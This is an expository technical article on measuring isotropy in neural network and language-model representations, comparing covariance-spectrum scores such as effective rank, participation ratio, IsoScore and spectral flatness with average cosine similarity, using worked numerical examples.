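# Isotropy and anisotropy of neural network representations: measuring the covariance spectrum and what a flat spectrum means for downstream use

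## Representations as clouds of points

A neural network turns each input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the input's representation, and computes its output from that vector. If the list has 768 numbers, the representation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. The cloud is isotropic if it spreads equally in every direction, and anisotropic if it spreads further in some directions than others. Its shape matters because people reuse the vectors. A search engine compares them to find similar documents, and a small classifier can take them as input in place of the raw text.

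Most research on the subject concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

### From tokens to vectors

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector in its input embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row contains $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's dimension. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives the usual sizes as 30,000 to 130,000 rows and 768 to 8,192 numbers per row.

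That row is the token's hidden state at layer 0. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the vector it received, which *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) writes as

$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i),$$

where $h^i$ is the hidden state at layer $i$ and $F^i$ is the layer's computation. The addition happens in two steps, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. First an attention block adds a weighted sum of information from the vectors at this position and, in models of the GPT type, the positions before it. Then a feed-forward block transforms the result at each position separately and adds its output too. The word "bank" in "river bank" and in "savings bank" starts from the same row of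 the table, and by the upper layers its two hidden states differ, because attention has mixed in different neighbours.

After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of the last hidden state with a token's unembedding vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

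One might measure the geometry of three objects, and the literature often calls all of them "embeddings". The two matrices are weights, which are fixed once training ends, and each is a cloud with one point per vocabulary entry. Hidden states exist only when text runs through the model. Their cloud depends on the text, the layer, and whether the researcher keeps the vector at every position or only at the last one.

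Some models "tie" the two matrices, using a single table for both jobs. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2, BERT and Gemma do this, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 learn two separate tables; Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion up. Separate tables end up very different. In an untied version of the OLMo-1B model, Lopardo and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between each token's input and output vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.012. Fitting the best linear map from one table to the other raised it to only 0.574.

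After linear alignment, the tied OLMo-1B table was closer to the untied output table (cosine 0.719) than to the untied input table (0.525). The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, but a second pair of models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, gave the same ordering. GPT-2 also ties its tables, so measurements of its "embeddings" describe something closer to an unembedding matrix.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models under varied settings and compared the unembedding matrix with the last-layer hidden states. The hidden states spread over more directions, and their geometry changed much less between training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the two should not be analysed interchangeably, and note that earlier papers had switched between them without clearly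 saying so.

### Mean, covariance and principal directions

Take a cloud of $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Its mean is the average point,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i .$$

When the points are rows of an embedding matrix, computing their mean requires choosing how to weight them. A plain average counts every row equally, even though "the" makes up almost 6% of English text and "isotropy" appears only about 3.5 times in a hundred million words. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) points out that frequent and rare words sit in different regions of the space, so weighting by frequency gives a different mean. Hidden states collected from running text don't raise this problem, because each word appears in the sample as often as it occurs in the text.

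The covariance matrix describes how the points scatter around the mean:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. (Statistical software often divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which multiplies every entry by the same factor and so doesn't affect isotropy.) The variance along any unit vector $v$, not only the coordinate axes, is $v^\top \Sigma v$.

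The first principal direction is the one with the largest variance. Each later one, up to the $d$-th, has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the vectors that $\Sigma$ stretches without turning, so $\Sigma v_j = \lambda_j v_j$. The stretching factors $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance along its own direction. Listed from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues form the covariance spectrum, and their sum is the total variance.

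A round cloud of points in two dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, has eigenvalues 1 and 1. Squeezing it into an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, while keeping the total variance at 2, changes the eigenvalues to 1.6 and 0.4. The principal directions are then the long and short axes. Squeezing the ellipse further, until it becomes a line, gives eigenvalues 2 and 0. In more dimensions the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and its longest axis is the first principal direction, as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) illustrates.

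Tilting the ellipse by 45 degrees leaves its eigenvalues at 1.6 and 0.4, but both coordinates then have variance 1, as they do for the disc. The stretch appears only in the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, which are 0.6. Comparing the variances of single coordinates can therefore miss anisotropy that the spectrum shows.

### What isotropy means

A cloud is isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix,

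$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I, \qquad \sigma^2 > 0 .$$

A cloud of points is isotropic when all eigenvalues of its covariance matrix equal the same value $\sigma^2$, so the spectrum is flat and the variance is the same in every direction. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) and *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) both use this definition. Any other cloud is anisotropic to some degree, and the extreme case is a cloud whose points all lie on a line.

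Whether a cloud of points is isotropic depends on the space that contains it. Rudman and colleagues consider a line, a disc and a ball in three dimensions. The disc is perfectly isotropic within its own plane, but it is not isotropic in three dimensions because the third eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is zero.

Isotropic clouds can have very different shapes. A solid ball, a solid cube, and four tight clusters at the corners of a square all have covariance proportional to the identity. Isotropy also does not guarantee that the vectors are useful. Santoso and colleagues prove this with an encoder that receives a text together with Gaussian noise, discards the text, and outputs the noise. The resulting cloud is exactly isotropic, but the vectors contain no information about the text.

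### Clouds far from the origin

Covariance ignores where the cloud is. A related matrix, the second-moment matrix, does not, because it leaves out the step of subtracting the mean:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top .$$

To see how the two relate, write each point as $x_i = \mu + (x_i - \mu)$ and multiply out. Two of the four resulting terms contain the deviation $x_i - \mu$ only once, and they vanish in the average because deviations from the mean sum to zero. This leaves

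$$M = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top .$$

The extra term, the outer product of the mean with itself, has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the squared length of the mean. The corresponding eigenvector points along the mean.

Moving the disc with eigenvalues 1 and 1 ten units to the right doesn't change its covariance, so it is still perfectly isotropic. But its second-moment matrix now has eigenvalues 101 and 1, and anyone who mistook that matrix for the covariance would report that one direction holds 99% of the variance. The points also now lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so two picked at random have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

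Much of the disagreement about transformers is over whether data like the shifted disc counts as isotropic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made anisotropy a topic in transformer research by finding that hidden states point in similar directions. It defines isotropy as uniformity of direction, which makes the shifted disc highly anisotropic. Rudman and colleagues reply that isotropy is "strictly a property of the covariance matrix" and that a score which changes with the mean measures something else. The choice of definition matters for GPT-2, whose mean vector had coordinates ranging from −32 to 198 when they measured it on a standard corpus of Wikipedia text.

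Mathematics textbooks do not settle whether isotropy depends on the mean. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) calls a random vector isotropic when its second-moment matrix is the identity, so the mean does matter under that definition. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) probably has the clearest usage, because it treats isotropy with respect to the mean vector and isotropy with respect to the covariance as separate properties.

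*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The vectors are the model's internal state after it has processed a whole sentence. The vector for "The cat sat on the mat" begins −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0032, and the vector for a sentence about quantum entanglement begins −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0033. The average cosine over ten unrelated sentences was 0.9999. The paper describes this as anisotropy. The cosine shows that the cloud is tiny compared with its distance from the origin, but it doesn't show whether the cloud is round or flat about its own mean.

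The two matrices are easy to confuse in practice. Programmers usually compute a spectrum by running a singular value decomposition on the table of vectors. If they forget to subtract the mean first, the squared singular values, divided by $n$, are the eigenvalues of $M$ rather than of $\Sigma$. Kim and You (2023) show in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* that when the mean is long compared with the differences in variance between directions, the first direction found is close to the direction of the mean, and the first singular value includes the mean's effect. *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) uses the term "covariance matrix" for a product of vectors without subtracting their mean, so the result in its title is roughly what one would expect of any cloud far from the origin.

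### Frozen features and linear probes

Transfer means using a network, or its representations, for a task other than the one it was trained on. The method that takes the least compute is to run the new inputs through the network, store the hidden states from some layer, and train a small model on them. These stored vectors are called frozen features because the new training does not change the network that produced them. Fine-tuning instead continues training the network's weights, which can change the shape of the cloud.

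When the small model is linear, researchers call it a linear probe. For each class $k$, it learns a weight vector $w_k$ and a number $b_k$, the bias. It then computes $w_k^\top x + b_k$ for a representation $x$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Ethayarajh states the premise that if a simple linear model can accurately predict a linguistic property, the representations already encode it. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the information may be present in a form that no linear model can use.

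A linear probe can in principle compensate for both a distant mean and stretching of the cloud. Its bias can cancel the mean. If an invertible matrix $A$ replaces every $x$ by $Ax$, then changing the probe's weights from $w_k$ to $(A^{-1})^\top w_k$ gives exactly the old scores. However, directions with little variance need large weights, which most training procedures penalise or are slow to reach.

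*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports cases where probes could not identify a word's language from the directions that hold most of the variance. The probes had to choose among ten languages, so guessing would score 0.1. On full hidden states they scored at least 0.96 at every layer of every model, including layers where a few directions dominated the variance. The study then split each cloud into the principal directions that together hold 98% of the variance and the remaining directions. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, probes on the high-variance part fell to about 0.09, no better than chance, while probes on the remaining directions reached 0.99. In two other model families, OPT and XGLM, probes on the high-variance part did as well as probes on the full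 hidden states.

Researchers disagree about whether a flat spectrum is useful. Some argue that anisotropy wastes capacity and blurs the differences between inputs. This view gained support when Mu and Viswanath improved older word vectors by removing their mean and a few top directions, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts. Others consider anisotropy harmless, and experiments in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) cast doubt on the value of correcting it. Still others think it can be useful. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues suggest that concentrating variance in a few directions may help a very large network generalise, and *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that perfect isotropy is incompatible with a classifier's training objective.

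## Scores computed from the covariance spectrum

A covariance spectrum is a list of $d$ eigenvalues, 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2. Researchers usually reduce this list to a single number when comparing layers or models. Several such scores are in common use, and they can differ widely for the same point cloud.

Most of the scores start from each direction's share of the total variance,

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

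The shares add up to 1, and in a flat spectrum each equals $1/d$. They don't depend on the size of the cloud, because doubling every vector multiplies all the eigenvalues by four. Rotating the cloud doesn't change them either.

Bernas and colleagues give a convenient example in four dimensions, with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.001. The largest direction holds 90.1% of the variance and the next two hold 9.0% and 0.9%, which leaves about 0.001% for the smallest. The common scores give these values:

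| Score | Formula | Most anisotropic | Flat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of $\lambda_i > 0$ | 1 | $d$ | 4 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i \log p_i)$ | 1 | $d$ | 1.42 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum\lambda_i)^2 / \sum\lambda_i^2$ | 1 | $d$ | 1.22 |
| Stable rank | $\sum\lambda_i / \lambda_1$ | 1 | $d$ | 1.11 |
| IsoScore | (participation ratio − 1) / ($d$ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.073 |
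| Spectral flatness | geometric mean / arithmetic mean of the $\lambda_i$ | 0 | 1 | 0.036 |
| Condition number | $\lambda_1 / \lambda_d$ | ∞ | 1 | 100,000 |
| Power-law exponent α | slope of $-\log\lambda_i$ against $\log i$ | ∞ | 0 | 3.3 to 7.4 |

### Counting directions

Rank, effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all count the directions in which a cloud spreads. If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, all four equal $k$. If the non-zero eigenvalues are unequal, the four counts differ, and all except the rank are usually fractions.

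Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, interprets such a fraction as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would match the data overall. This number doesn't describe the shape of the data cloud. Del Giudice compares the effective ranks of several ellipsoids with the same volume. The one with an effective rank of exactly 2 is elongated, not disc-like, while a flattened one much closer to a disc has an effective rank of 2.5.

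Plain rank is the least useful of the four scores on real data, because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny positive numbers and the count then needs a cut-off. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard rule for the singular values of the data table, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. A singular value counts if its ratio to the largest one exceeds about $10^{-7}$ times the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is larger. In the four-eigenvalue example this ratio is 0.0032 for the smallest singular value, so the rule gives rank 4 with 25,600 points and rank 3 with 40,000 points from the same cloud.

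Effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), were interested in problems where one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Rank changes in whole steps, so gradient methods can't lower it gradually. They replaced it with a smooth quantity built on Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

which is 0 when one direction has all the variance and $\log d$ when every direction has the same share. Taking the exponential turns the entropy back into a number of directions. In the example the four terms are 0.094, 0.217, 0.042 and 0.0001, so $H = 0.353$ and the effective rank is $e^{0.353} = 1.42$.

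Roy and Vetterli show how effective rank differs from rank using four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation $\rho$ and opposite variables have correlation $\rho^2$. The rank is 4 whenever $|\rho| < 1$. Their formula gives an effective rank of 4 at $\rho = 0$, 3.08 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.49 at $\rho = 0.9$.

They also use Campbell's 1960 result to give effective rank a concrete meaning. If we draw $R$ independent random vectors with the given covariance and form all the products of one component from each, describing these products exactly takes $d^R$ coefficients. A smaller number $K$ of coefficients is enough for an approximation whose error vanishes as $R$ grows. The $R$-th root of $K$, which is the number of coefficients needed per vector, tends to the effective rank.

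The participation ratio has a simpler interpretation. If one picks two units of variance at random, $\sum p_i^2$ is the probability that both lie along the same principal direction, and the participation ratio is one divided by that probability. In the example the probability is 0.82, so the ratio is 1.22. The ratio also takes little computation because it doesn't require finding the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries.

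Stable rank is $1/p_1$, which is $1/0.901 = 1.11$ in the example. It depends only on the top direction's share. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that this score is also called NE Sum, and that the two agree only for centred data. Stable rank is usually defined on the raw data matrix, so for the round disc ten units from the origin it is 1.01, while NE Sum is 2.

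### One formula for the four ranks

All four counts are cases of a single formula,

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where the sum runs over the non-zero shares and $q$, the order, sets how much weight large shares get. The logarithm of $D_q$ is the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's.

- At $q = 0$ every non-zero share contributes 1 to the sum, so $D_0$ is the rank.
- At $q = 1$ the exponent is undefined, but as $q$ approaches 1 the formula approaches $\exp(H)$, the effective rank.
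- At $q = 2$ it is $1/\sum p_i^2$, the participation ratio.
- As $q$ goes to infinity the largest share swamps the others, and $D_q$ approaches $1/p_1$, the stable rank.

The four always fall in the same order. To see why, take one factor of $p_i$ out of each term and invert the formula:

$$\frac{1}{D_q} = \Big(\sum_i p_i \cdot p_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(q-1)} .$$

The right-hand side is an average of the shares in which each share is weighted by itself. More exactly, it is their power mean of order $q-1$. For $q = 0, 1, 2$ and infinity, this is the harmonic mean, the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the maximum. Power means never decrease as the order rises, so $D_q$ never increases:

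$$\text{rank} \;\ge\; \text{effective rank} \;\ge\; \text{participation ratio} \;\ge\; \text{stable rank}.$$

The counts are all equal only if the non-zero eigenvalues are. In the example they are 4, 1.42, 1.22 and 1.11.

Those last three are close together because the spectrum is short. In high dimensions the gaps can be much larger. If one of 768 directions holds half of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the rank is 768, the effective rank 55, the participation ratio 4.0 and the stable rank 2. A paper that reports 55 effective dimensions and a paper that reports 4 could describe the same layer. *Effective Dimensionality Estimation*, the documentation of the Python package DRIADA, makes the choice of score explicit by listing $q$ as a setting that the user can change, with a default of 2.

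Arputharaj and colleagues compared stable rank with RankMe, a version of effective rank computed from singular values, on artificial spectra with $\lambda_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, in 100 to 5,000 dimensions. They divided both scores by $d$. Both are highest when the spectrum is flat. As the spectrum departs from flatness, stable rank immediately falls steeply, while RankMe barely changes at first. Stable rank is therefore better at detecting small departures from a flat spectrum, provided they affect the top eigenvalue.

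Dividing by $d$ doesn't fully remove the effect of dimension. For spectra that decay from the top eigenvalue ($\alpha > 0$), both normalised scores still fell as $d$ grew, so a wider model with the same decay rate would look more anisotropic.

### The IsoScore algorithm

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to be 0 for a line and 1 for any isotropic cloud. Their algorithm has five steps in the notation used here.

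1. Rotate the cloud so that its principal directions become the coordinate axes. The covariance matrix is now diagonal, with the eigenvalues on its diagonal.
2. Treat the eigenvalues as a vector $\lambda$ and rescale it to length $\sqrt d$, giving $\hat\lambda = \sqrt d\,\lambda/\lVert\lambda\rVert$. A flat spectrum becomes a vector of ones.
3. Measure the distance from $\hat\lambda$ to the vector of ones, and divide by the largest value that distance can take. This gives the isotropy defect,
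$$\delta = \frac{\lVert\hat\lambda - \mathbf 1\rVert}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}} .$$
4. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions used, $k = \big(d - \delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2/d$.
5. Since $k$ runs from 1 to $d$, rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The IsoScore is $(k-1)/(d-1)$.

For the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.001, the rescaled vector is roughly (1.990, 0.199, 0.020, 0.00002). Its distance from (1, 1, 1, 1) is 1.893 and the largest possible distance is 2, so $\delta = 0.946$. Step 4 gives $k = 1.22$, and step 5 gives an IsoScore of 0.073.

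The value of $k$ is the participation ratio, and this is true for every spectrum. Write PR for the participation ratio and expand the squared distance in step 3. The vectors $\hat\lambda$ and $\mathbf 1$ both have squared length $d$, so

$$\lVert\hat\lambda-\mathbf 1\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\sum_i\hat\lambda_i = 2d - 2\sqrt{d\cdot\mathrm{PR}} .$$

The last equality holds because $\sum\hat\lambda_i = \sqrt d\,\sum\lambda_i/\lVert\lambda\rVert$, and $\sum\lambda_i/\lVert\lambda\rVert$ is the square root of the participation ratio. Dividing by $2(d-\sqrt d)$ to get $\delta^2$ and substituting into step 4 leaves

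$$k = \frac{\big(\sqrt{d\cdot \mathrm{PR}}\big)^2}{d} = \mathrm{PR}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}.$$

Bernas and colleagues reach the same closed form for IsoScore\*, a variant that uses a regularised estimate of the covariance matrix and suits training by gradient descent. For a fixed dimension, IsoScore and the participation ratio therefore carry the same information. IsoScore adds a scale from 0 to 1 on which each extra direction counts equally. In nine dimensions, a cloud that spreads evenly over $k$ of them scores $(k-1)/8$, which rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125.

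IsoScore can make high-dimensional point clouds look more anisotropic than they are. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.01 corresponds to a participation ratio of 8.7. Under Rudman and colleagues' formula, the number of dimensions used is never below 1, so their statement that GPT and GPT-2 representations do not use even a single dimension isotropically can't be literally right.

### Effective rank and spectral flatness

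Spectral flatness divides the geometric mean of the eigenvalues by their arithmetic mean. The example's four eigenvalues multiply to 1, so their geometric mean is 1. Their arithmetic mean is 27.75, so the flatness is $1/27.75 = 0.036$.

Flatness doesn't belong to the family $D_q$, but it has a close relationship with effective rank. Both measure how far the shares $p$ are from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every direction $1/d$. The tool for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

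$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i},$$

which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so there are two divergences to compute. Starting from the shares gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_i p_i\log(d\,p_i) = \log d - H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\|u)} = \frac{e^H}{d} = \frac{\text{effective rank}}{d}.$$

Starting from the uniform distribution gives

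$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac1d\sum_i\log(d\,p_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{-\mathrm{KL}(u\|p)} = d\,\Big(\prod_i p_i\Big)^{1/d} = \text{spectral flatness}.$$

Effective rank depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\|u)$ weights each direction's logarithm by its share of the variance, $p_i$. Flatness is based on $\mathrm{KL}(u\|p)$, which weights all directions equally. Since the logarithm of a tiny share is a large negative number, small eigenvalues can have the largest effect on flatness.

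Dividing the smallest eigenvalue in the example by 10,000 barely changes effective rank, which goes from 1.4239 to 1.4237, but reduces flatness tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.0036. If that eigenvalue is zero, flatness is zero too, even if all the other eigenvalues are equal. This happens whenever the sample has no more points than dimensions, because the estimated covariance matrix then has at least one zero eigenvalue.

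The scores can also disagree in the opposite way. In the 768-dimensional cloud with half of its variance in one direction, the other 767 eigenvalues are equal. Flatness is 0.505, about halfway up its scale, while the IsoScore is 0.004. Flatness therefore understates the importance of a single dominant direction, but it is the more sensitive score for finding directions with almost no variance.

Statisticians have used the same ratio since 1940, when John Mauchly proposed a test of whether Gaussian data come from a distribution whose covariance is proportional to the identity. Mauchly's statistic is

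$$W = \frac{\det\Sigma}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/d)^d},$$

where the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and the trace is their sum. $W$ is therefore spectral flatness raised to the power $d$, about 0.0000017 in the example. Mauchly's test asks whether a spectrum is exactly flat. No trained network is likely to meet that standard, and with enough data the test rejects even a trivial departure, so its p-value is a poor measure of how anisotropic a cloud is.

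### Condition number and power-law exponent

Some authors define the condition number as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is 100,000 in the example. Others use the corresponding ratio of singular values of the centered data matrix, which is the square root of the first ratio, or 316. When the condition number is large, small changes in the data can cause large changes in the least-squares solution for a linear readout.

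Arputharaj and colleagues compute the condition number from singular values and leave out any that are zero, so the score can improve when the cloud loses a direction. For example, if the fourth eigenvalue falls from 0.001 to exactly zero, the condition number drops from 316 to 10.

The condition number also depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For example, one cloud in 1,000 dimensions might have eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, so a few directions have much more variance than the rest. Another might have eigenvalues proportional to 1,000, 999, 998 and so on down to 1, so most directions have similar variance and only a few have very little. Both clouds have a singular-value condition number of 31.6, but the first has a participation ratio of 34 and the second has one of 750.

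A power-law exponent, by contrast, is meant to summarise the whole curve. If $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a plot of $\log\lambda_i$ against $\log i$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A flat spectrum has $\alpha = 0$. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, estimated $\alpha$ for image networks. They took the idea from neuroscience, where recordings from mouse visual cortex had shown variances falling roughly as $1/i$, or $\alpha$ close to 1.

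Their definition requires the power law to hold only over some range of eigenvalues, so anyone fitting α must choose the range. Fitting a line to all four eigenvalues of the example gives α = 7.4. Leaving out the smallest gives 4.1, and using only the top two gives 3.3. Four eigenvalues are too few for a realistic fit, but the choice of range also matters in full-size spectra. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted α for 260 image models and correlated it with accuracy on a flower-recognition task. When they fitted the line from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the way down the spectrum, the correlation was about +0.3. When they stopped the fit halfway down, it was −0.29. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers know of no theoretical reason to prefer one range over another.

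Many real spectra aren't straight lines on this plot. Among models with about 1,000 dimensions, Arputharaj and colleagues found spectra with a long, nearly flat stretch followed by a sharp drop. The slope of a line fitted to such a curve depends mostly on how much of the drop the fit includes. An exponent is close to meaningless without its fitting range, and it is informative only if the plot looks straight over that range.

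### Conventions that change the value

The name "effective rank" refers to two incompatible scores, both of which follow Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition. They define effective rank through the singular values of whatever matrix is supplied. These are the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ for a covariance matrix but $\sqrt{n\lambda_i}$ for a centred table of $n$ vectors, which gives different shares of the total. Santoso and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and say that RankMe does not. Garrido and colleagues apply RankMe to the singular values of the table of vectors.

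Taking square roots brings the values closer together. In the four-eigenvalue example, the singular values are proportional to 10, 3.16, 1 and 0.03, so the largest share falls from 90% to 70% and the effective rank rises from 1.42 to 2.19. Effective rank computed from singular values is never smaller than effective rank computed from eigenvalues, and in high dimensions the difference can reverse the conclusion. For the 768-dimensional cloud with half of its variance in one direction, the effective rank is 55 from eigenvalues, which suggests severe anisotropy, but 708 from singular values, which suggests a nearly flat spectrum.

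The participation ratio has the same weakness. Putting singular values where the formula expects eigenvalues gives 1.82 in the four-eigenvalue example instead of 1.22.

Eigenvalues have a modest mathematical advantage. Adding two uncorrelated random vectors adds their covariance matrices, and Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank of the summed matrix is at most the sum of the two effective ranks, as with ordinary rank. They could not establish whether this holds for arbitrary matrices, such as tables of data. Eigenvalues are also the variances that the definition of isotropy refers to.

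Centring also causes mismatches. The RankMe formula doesn't subtract the mean, and Ghosh and colleagues likewise use the second-moment matrix, although they call it the covariance matrix. Without centring, a mean far from the origin lowers every rank-like score. It affects α less if the fit starts further down the spectrum, because the mean adds only one direction and can shift the later eigenvalues by at most one place.

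Some software first standardises each coordinate to variance 1, which replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. Del Giudice notes that the effective dimension then reaches its maximum whenever the variables are uncorrelated, even if their variances are very unequal. If the principal directions of the four-eigenvalue cloud are its coordinate axes, for example, its correlation matrix is the identity and every rank-like score is 4. Standardising therefore removes the anisotropy that comes from one coordinate having a much larger variance than the rest.

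Even two RankMe values may come from different layers. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the output of the projector, a small network that sits on top of the main one during training. Developers usually discard the projector afterwards, so Arputharaj and colleagues used the main network's output instead. Two published scores are comparable only if both papers used the same matrix, centring and layer.

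### Information that the spectrum leaves out

Two clouds with the same eigenvalues get the same score even if their principal directions have nothing in common. Bernas and colleagues encountered this limitation when testing whether a particular set of directions was responsible for the anisotropy they had measured. Removing the directions and checking whether IsoScore rises is an unreliable test, because the score can fall even when those directions held nearly all of the variance. In the four-eigenvalue example, the top two directions hold 99.1% of the variance, but removing them leaves eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001 and lowers IsoScore from 0.073 to 0.002. Bernas and colleagues therefore combine the score with tests that compare the chosen directions against other sets of the same size.

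The spectrum also doesn't measure curvature. Points spaced evenly around a circle have equal variance in both directions, so their spectrum is flat and their participation ratio is 2, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate each point. Del Giudice calls the number of variables needed to locate the points the intrinsic dimension and warns against confusing it with effective dimension, which can be larger or smaller.

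Spectral scores also do not separate signal from noise. Adding independent noise with variance 10 to every direction of the four-eigenvalue cloud changes its eigenvalues to 110, 20, 11 and 10.001. The participation ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.79, and the IsoScore from 0.073 to 0.26, even though the vectors have become less informative. Arputharaj and colleagues suspect a similar problem with effective rank in real networks, because it counts every direction with high variance, including those that do not help distinguish between classes.

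Santoso and colleagues found that representations with nearly the same effective rank can differ greatly in how well they identify the original text. They trained two versions of a model that turns misspelled or corrupted text into a sequence of vectors. One learned mainly to match the vectors of the clean text, and the other learned to predict the clean text's characters. On 40,000 held-out sequences, the effective ranks of the two sets of averaged vectors were nearly identical. The researchers then searched for each clean original using the vectors and the correct text length. The version trained to match vectors ranked the right text first 13.5% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the version trained to predict characters.

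## Scores based on angles, and errors from small samples

Many papers measure isotropy without computing a spectrum. Most of them use average cosine similarity, and some use a score based on the partition function, the sum used to normalize a language model's outputs into probabilities. Both depend on the mean of the representations, so they can contradict every spectral score.

### Average cosine similarity

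To compute this score, draw $N$ random pairs of representations $(x_i, y_i)$ and average the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\bar c = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{x_i^\top y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}.$$

Ethayarajh treats an average of 0 as isotropic and an average near 1 as extremely anisotropic. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Some papers reverse the scale. Rudman and colleagues, for example, report one minus the absolute value of the average, so 1 means isotropy.

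A short derivation shows what the score measures. If $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the cloud, their inner product averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The squared length of a single draw averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, where the trace is the total variance. If all the vectors have similar lengths, dividing the first quantity by the second gives

$$\bar c \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

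Average cosine measures how far the cloud of representations is from the origin compared with its overall spread. It depends on the covariance matrix only through its trace, so how the variance is divided among directions doesn't affect it.

Average cosine can make a perfectly isotropic cloud look strongly anisotropic and a line of points look perfectly isotropic. A cloud in 768 dimensions with identity covariance and a mean of 3 in every coordinate has an IsoScore of 1. Its mean has squared length $9\times768 = 6{,}912$ and its total variance is 768, so its average cosine is $6{,}912/7{,}680 = 0.9$. If the points instead lie on a line in the same space, placed symmetrically about the origin, half of the pairs point the same way and half point opposite ways, so the average cosine is 0. The IsoScore of the line is also 0.

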